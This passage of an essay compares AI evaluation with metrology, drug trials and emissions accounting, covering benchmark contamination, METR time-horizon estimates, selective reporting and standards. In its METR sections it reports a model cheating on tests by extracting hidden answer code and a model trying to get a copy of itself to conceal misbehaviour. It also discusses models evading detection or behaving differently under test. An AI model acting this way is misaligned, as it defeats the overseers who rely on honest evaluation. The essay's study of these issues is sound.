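The document leaves out tests of agents, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. It therefore covers the kind of test in the first exercise, but not most of what the members did together in the second and third. It also does not cover how to interpret results, including what score should worry a government. Whether a model exceeded such a limit would also depend on the prompts. If a government had required additional safeguards for every model that scored above 80% on SQuAD2.0, Llama 3.1 would have needed them based on the American score, but not the British or Singaporean one.

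UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members have pursued some of the open questions separately. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as test data on weapons. France's advised evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and ask which result would change a decision. The members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

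## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluation

Which lessons AI evaluators can use from the older regimes depends on how AI models differ from what those regimes measure. For example, a gauge block keeps its length while it travels between laboratories for a year and a half, but in that time a developer may replace an AI model several times, and the test that evaluators chose for it may become too easy to be useful.

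| Question | Measurement standards | Drug tests | Emissions inventories | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stable measurand? | Yes, for most quantities | Yes, within each type of study | Yes, though partly by convention | Rarely, because models and tests change within months |
| Who gains when others accept a result? | Exporters and their laboratories | Drug companies, and patients who get a drug sooner | Governments, which avoid inventing their own methods | Developers and buyers, where someone requires a test |
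| Does the reporter gain from a particular number? | Somewhat, from a small stated uncertainty | Yes, from a pass | Yes, under a binding limit | Yes, from high scores on some tests and low scores on others |
| Can someone else measure the same thing? | Yes, with a travelling object | Yes, by paying for a second study | Partly, from the air | Yes for open models, but only with the developer's help for many tests of closed ones |
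| Who revises the method, and how fast? | Specialist committees, over years | Regulators and companies, over years | Governments by consensus, over a decade or more | Anyone, within months, while formal standards take longer |

### Is there a stable measurand?

SWE-bench is a family of programming benchmarks whose tasks come from the histories of real software projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the code, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI published a version called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 because of growing contamination, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A benchmark is contaminated when models have been trained on its contents, which can raise their scores without improving their programming ability. OpenAI recommended a harder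 version, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation in July.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reasons. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI ran an automatic filter over the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, which flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated each of these, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, while others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

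These numbers make the top score of 80.3% hard to interpret. The model passed about 587 tasks, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It may have passed some because the tests were weak, and others because it guessed or remembered what the original programmers had written.

"Programming ability" is as loose a description as "the weight of the truck". In its July guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to state what their definition of an ability leaves out. Its members also warn that automatic scoring leads evaluators to favour abilities that a computer can easily score. An evaluator can always make a measurand stable by narrowing it, for example to the share of these 731 tasks that a model passes with this harness. But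 few people care about that share for its own sake. Drug regulators accept the peak concentration in the blood because they have reasons to think that it predicts how a generic will work in patients. Evaluators have much less evidence that links a benchmark score to what a model will do when an office worker or a criminal uses it.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and the time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same test (METR 2026).

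| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 | Not stated |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

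The estimates differ so much partly because the horizon depends on a fitted curve. A simple version gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model passes 85% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points has a horizon of 12 hours. If the evaluator counts some cheating as success and the pass rate on the 16-hour tasks becomes 70%, the horizon rises to about 226 hours, although nobody has tested the model on tasks longer than 16 hours. METR warns that 270 hours is well beyond the range where its own tasks give reliable results, and it did not consider any of its three estimates robust.

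More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to count the cheating. A company that wants finished work should probably count it as failure. A government that worries about hacking may care more that the model found the hidden code at all. Two laboratories could agree on every log entry and still publish horizons that differ by a factor of more than twenty, just as two truck operators can disagree about whether to include the driver. They have to agree on how to count cheating before they compare results. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the laboratories would need to compare those too.

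### Who gains when others accept a result?

Savings on repeated tests did much to keep the older common methods in use, and the same could happen in AI. If *n* governments each require an evaluation that costs *c*, a developer saves

(n − 1) × c

when all of them accept one result. At an invented cost of 2 million, that comes to 18 million with ten governments and nothing with one.

The saving therefore depends on how many governments require tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, but the Act does not explicitly call for audits of how companies evaluate their models. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the US administration was moving to punish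 states that passed their own AI rules, and that it had not yet proposed a national standard.

Where no government asks for a test, a developer saves nothing by having its results accepted abroad. Participants would then have less incentive to maintain mutual recognition than in metrology, where an institute that loses recognition loses customers. Private buyers could supply some of the missing demand. For example, a bank would not need to pay for its own evaluation if it trusted a published one and the test conditions resembled its use of the model.

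Evaluators already benefit from sharing software, and they don't need a regulator to do so. When the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, ran SWE-bench Pro, it found faults in Harbor, the framework it used to run the tests. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how it contributed the corrections, which are now available to other Harbor users.

### Does the reporter gain from a particular number?

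A metrology institute always prefers a small uncertainty, and a drug company always prefers a pass, but the result an AI developer prefers depends on the test. A high programming score attracts customers, whereas a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much of an evaluation the developer decides for itself. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, assessed the models and announced the outcome. It treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The outcome may still be right, and a company determined to avoid safeguards would be unlikely to report two High ratings. But a developer that did want to avoid them could understate a model's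 dangerous capabilities without falsifying any scores, by spending weeks refining prompts for a programming test and only an afternoon on those for a test of dangerous capabilities.

Companies can also report selectively by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model has an even chance of leading on any benchmark. If one company tests both models on ten benchmarks, its own model has a 62% chance of leading on at least five, and the company can publish a table showing only those. About a quarter of the time, each model leads on five, so each company can publish a table of the five it won.

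It is hard to tell how often this happens, because readers rarely see the results that a company left out. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that about 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and the developers none. Without these settings, nobody can rule out that a company chose its best results, though the gaps do not prove that it did.

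*PREP-Eval v1.0* partly addresses selective reporting by having evaluators register their plan before they begin and later explain any departure from it. However, a developer can still run the tests privately first and then register the ones that went well. In China's drug inspections, inspectors found the unreported runs in computer logs. Similarly, a registered plan would be worth more if an outsider could compare it with the developer's logs.

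AI evaluators could also copy the Kyoto Protocol's adjustments, which erred against a country that could not support its emissions estimate. A reviewer who finds that a developer made little effort to elicit a dangerous capability could treat the model as more capable than its score suggests until the developer supplies better evidence. This would give the developer a reason to test thoroughly, but it would require a body with the authority to enforce the reviewer's judgment.

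### Can someone else measure the same thing?

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open model such as Llama 3.1. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so outsiders can test the version that customers use but need the developer's help to see more.

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own harness and answered a questionnaire about risks. This is more than ordinary customers get, and it let METR observe things that a score would not show, such as the model reasoning about its test environment.

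METR gave up some independence in exchange for this access. It signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. FDA inspectors work under no such condition, and a metrology institute cannot keep its deviation from the reference value out of an approved report.

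The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independence and supply expertise the company lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developers' judgement.

Even when an outsider repeats a test, agreement may prove little. The Center for AI Safety checked its setup by reproducing the result OpenAI had reported for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on SWE-bench Pro. The match is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test as it claimed, but no evidence that the tasks were sound, because both organisations used the same broken tasks. The ozone laboratories' decades of agreement had a similar weakness.

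Such repetitions are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Evidence on AI progress over time comes from even fewer sources. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative findings from the public record up to August 2026, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon programme. If source *i* supplies a share sᵢ of the findings, the effective number of sources is

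N = 1 / Σsᵢ²

Four equal sources would score 4 on this measure, but Costa's collection scores only 1.85 despite including 16 sources. The collection is only a sample, but 52 results from the same tasks and the same curve-fitting method can all share one error. Costa does not blame METR for this. Other organisations would have to run comparable long-term programmes before anyone could estimate METR's bias.

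### What could play the part of the atmosphere?

AI evaluation has nothing quite as independent of the reporter as measurements of the air, but some checks come closer than others.

One option is to test models on data that their developers have never seen. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which developers can volunteer models for such tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). NIST keeps the data in a closed environment, so nobody can train a model on it. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are far removed from the dangers that most worry governments. A developer that expects a poor result can also decline to take part, whereas Solvay could not prevent others from measuring its factory's emissions downwind.

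Records of incidents, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, are another candidate. Victims and journalists can report an incident without the developer's permission. To estimate how often a model misbehaves, though, an analyst has to know more than the number of reports:

reports = uses × rate of harmful behaviour × chance that a case becomes public

Suppose people use a model 100 million times and six incidents become public. If half of all incidents become public, one occurs about every eight million uses. If only one in a hundred becomes public, the rate is 50 times higher. Atmospheric scientists face a similar problem, but they can use weather records to calculate how much of a factory's gas should reach each station. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate what share of AI incidents reaches the news, and often only the developer knows the number of uses.

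Incident records can still expose a large gap between what was reported and what happened, as the Swiss mountain station did for Italy's HFC-23 emissions. If a developer has claimed that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, one well-documented case refutes the claim. A year without incidents is much weaker evidence for the claim, because criminals may not have tried the attack, or may have succeeded unnoticed.

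Developers also keep internal records, which are more detailed but under their control. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of its models and shared some incidents with METR, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the company had detected and disclosed these incidents. It might worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, a traditional test before release could not show whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. An AI model might itself behave differently during a test, which a truck on a scale does not do, even if the haulier takes extra care on the day of the inspection.

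### Who revises the method, and how fast?

If an international committee had taken as long to adopt SWE-bench Pro as regulators took to agree on the nine-month animal study, the benchmark would have been obsolete for years by the time it was adopted.

A single company can move much faster, as OpenAI did when it recommended the benchmark and dropped it within months. But its competitors can keep quoting their scores on it, and readers may then compare results from different tests. The ozone networks avoided this by changing their common value together.

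According to the outline for its proposed testing standard, NIST does not expect to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too fast. It wants to give evaluators a framework for designing their own. It intends to hand the draft to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and after that to have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Such a framework should go out of date slowly, but two evaluators can both follow it and still produce scores that are not comparable.

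In key comparisons, metrologists use a new travelling object each time but keep the rules for handling it, stating uncertainties and correcting mistakes much the same for years. AI institutes could likewise combine speed and stability by fixing their rules for recording prompts, counting cheating and checking automatic judges, while replacing the tasks as often as necessary.

They would then have to link the new tasks to the old ones, as metrologists link their comparisons. A single correction is often enough in metrology, but AI scores may need more. When METR revised its set of tasks, seven of the models in Costa's sample had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, their horizons rose 1.206 times as fast on the new version as on the old (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one model's horizon was 16 times another's on the old tasks, it would be about 28 times as long on the new ones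 (95% interval 17 to 47). Anyone who joined the two series on a chart without converting them could mistake part of this difference for progress. Costa estimates that evaluators would need roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions to detect a distortion of 10% reliably.

Linking by tasks instead of models raises a different problem, because the tasks must stay secret for as long as evaluators reuse them. The Canadian institute argued for withholding some test data partly for this reason, according to the UK AI Security Institute. But outsiders cannot check secret tasks for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. As a compromise, several institutes could inspect the tasks in confidence and publish them after retiring them.

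### What others have drawn from older fields

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* makes recommendations to policymakers based on eight case studies of testing in other fields. The company commissioned the case studies from academic and industry experts. It sells AI, so it has a stake in which lessons governments adopt.

In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call for a metrology of AI, among other research priorities that they discussed with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They want measurements of AI risk to be precise and repeatable so that developers and governments can use smaller safety margins. If the limit were 80%, for example, a cautious regulator might accept scores up to 78% with an uncertainty of 2 points, but only up to 70% with an uncertainty of 10, and so might reject many models that were actually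 below the limit. Song and colleagues also call for secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it. They deliberately left policy aside, so they do not propose who should run these facilities or what should happen if a model fails.

Metrology institutes have offered to do part of the work. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Duncan, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, writes that such institutes are independent of the companies and experienced in tracing a result to a primary standard with a stated uncertainty. The laboratory would gain work if governments accepted this argument. The argument is convincing for AI that processes measurements, such as software that reads medical scans, because an institute can calibrate the scanner and supply reference images. It is weaker for general-purpose models because no institute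 holds a primary standard for reasoning or hacking ability.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the difficulty that "capability", unlike length, covers many overlapping attributes that lack clear definitions. These attributes vary with context, evaluators can observe them only indirectly, and the system itself may change between measurements. Perrier proposes combining metrology with psychometrics, the science of measuring traits such as intelligence and personality, and with a mathematical theory of when numbers can represent a quality.

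Under that theory, a single scale of capability requires that if model A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Suppose that three tests rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If "more capable" means winning most of the tests, no single number can express the ranking, however carefully the institutes run the tests. They can still publish an average, but the order then depends on how they weight the tests, much as the weight for methane affects which countries look worst. Perrier offers an outline that evaluators can't yet use to calibrate anything.

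Legal metrologists, who oversee instruments such as petrol pumps and electricity meters, approach AI through certification. OIML's *International Standards on AI* alerts OIML members to a draft, ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design schemes for checking whether AI systems meet requirements, with comments due by 3 November 2026. It also lists a 2025 standard for the bodies that audit companies' AI management systems. Like the OECD's reviews of national inspectors and the quality reviews of metrology institutes, these texts concern the competence of those doing the checking and how well organizations are managed, so a company could pass a management audit and still publish a poor benchmark result.

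### The objection that an evaluation is not a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to the comparison behind most of these proposals. They follow NIST in defining a technical standard as an agreed way of carrying out a process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. They argue that in AI the evaluations came first and now stand in for standards that nobody has agreed on.

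They see this as a transfer of power. A company that releases a benchmark for child safety or election misinformation presents itself as an expert on those subjects, although its staff may mainly know software. Questions about whom to protect, and from what, then look like technical problems the company can solve. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and there is no agreement on which one suits which purpose, a company can choose the ones that make it look good.

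Abdu and Jacobs also think the comparison helps companies delay regulation. They cite US Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and that governments should fund research on measurement. They read this testimony as making a case for delay and putting industry's expertise at the centre. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because it would give more authority to the political choices hidden in the evaluations.

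Their complaint about flattering benchmarks is an argument for harmonized methods, because a developer that has to use a common test, with rules fixed in advance, has less room to choose a flattering one. Some of the deliberation they find lacking has also begun, since NIST's draft is meant to go through the consensus procedures of ISO and IEC. Amodei was right that the tests are immature, as the SWE-bench audit confirms, but that isn't a reason to delay. Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States required safety tests long before they harmonized them.

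A common method also leaves each government free to set its own limit, as the ICH guidelines do. This only partly answers the objection, because the method itself can contain a political choice. The IPCC's definition of managed land affects which countries appear to absorb carbon, and no measurement could have settled that definition. In AI evaluation, deciding what counts as a harmful answer to a question about medicine or elections is a similar choice, made before any government sets a limit.

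Abdu and Jacobs accept evaluation as a tool of government, but they want standards to come first. They also want experts on the relevant harms, and people who might suffer those harms, to help write both the standards and the evaluations. The FDA requested comments on the nine-month animal study and received none, which suggests that inviting these groups will not be enough to get them to take part.
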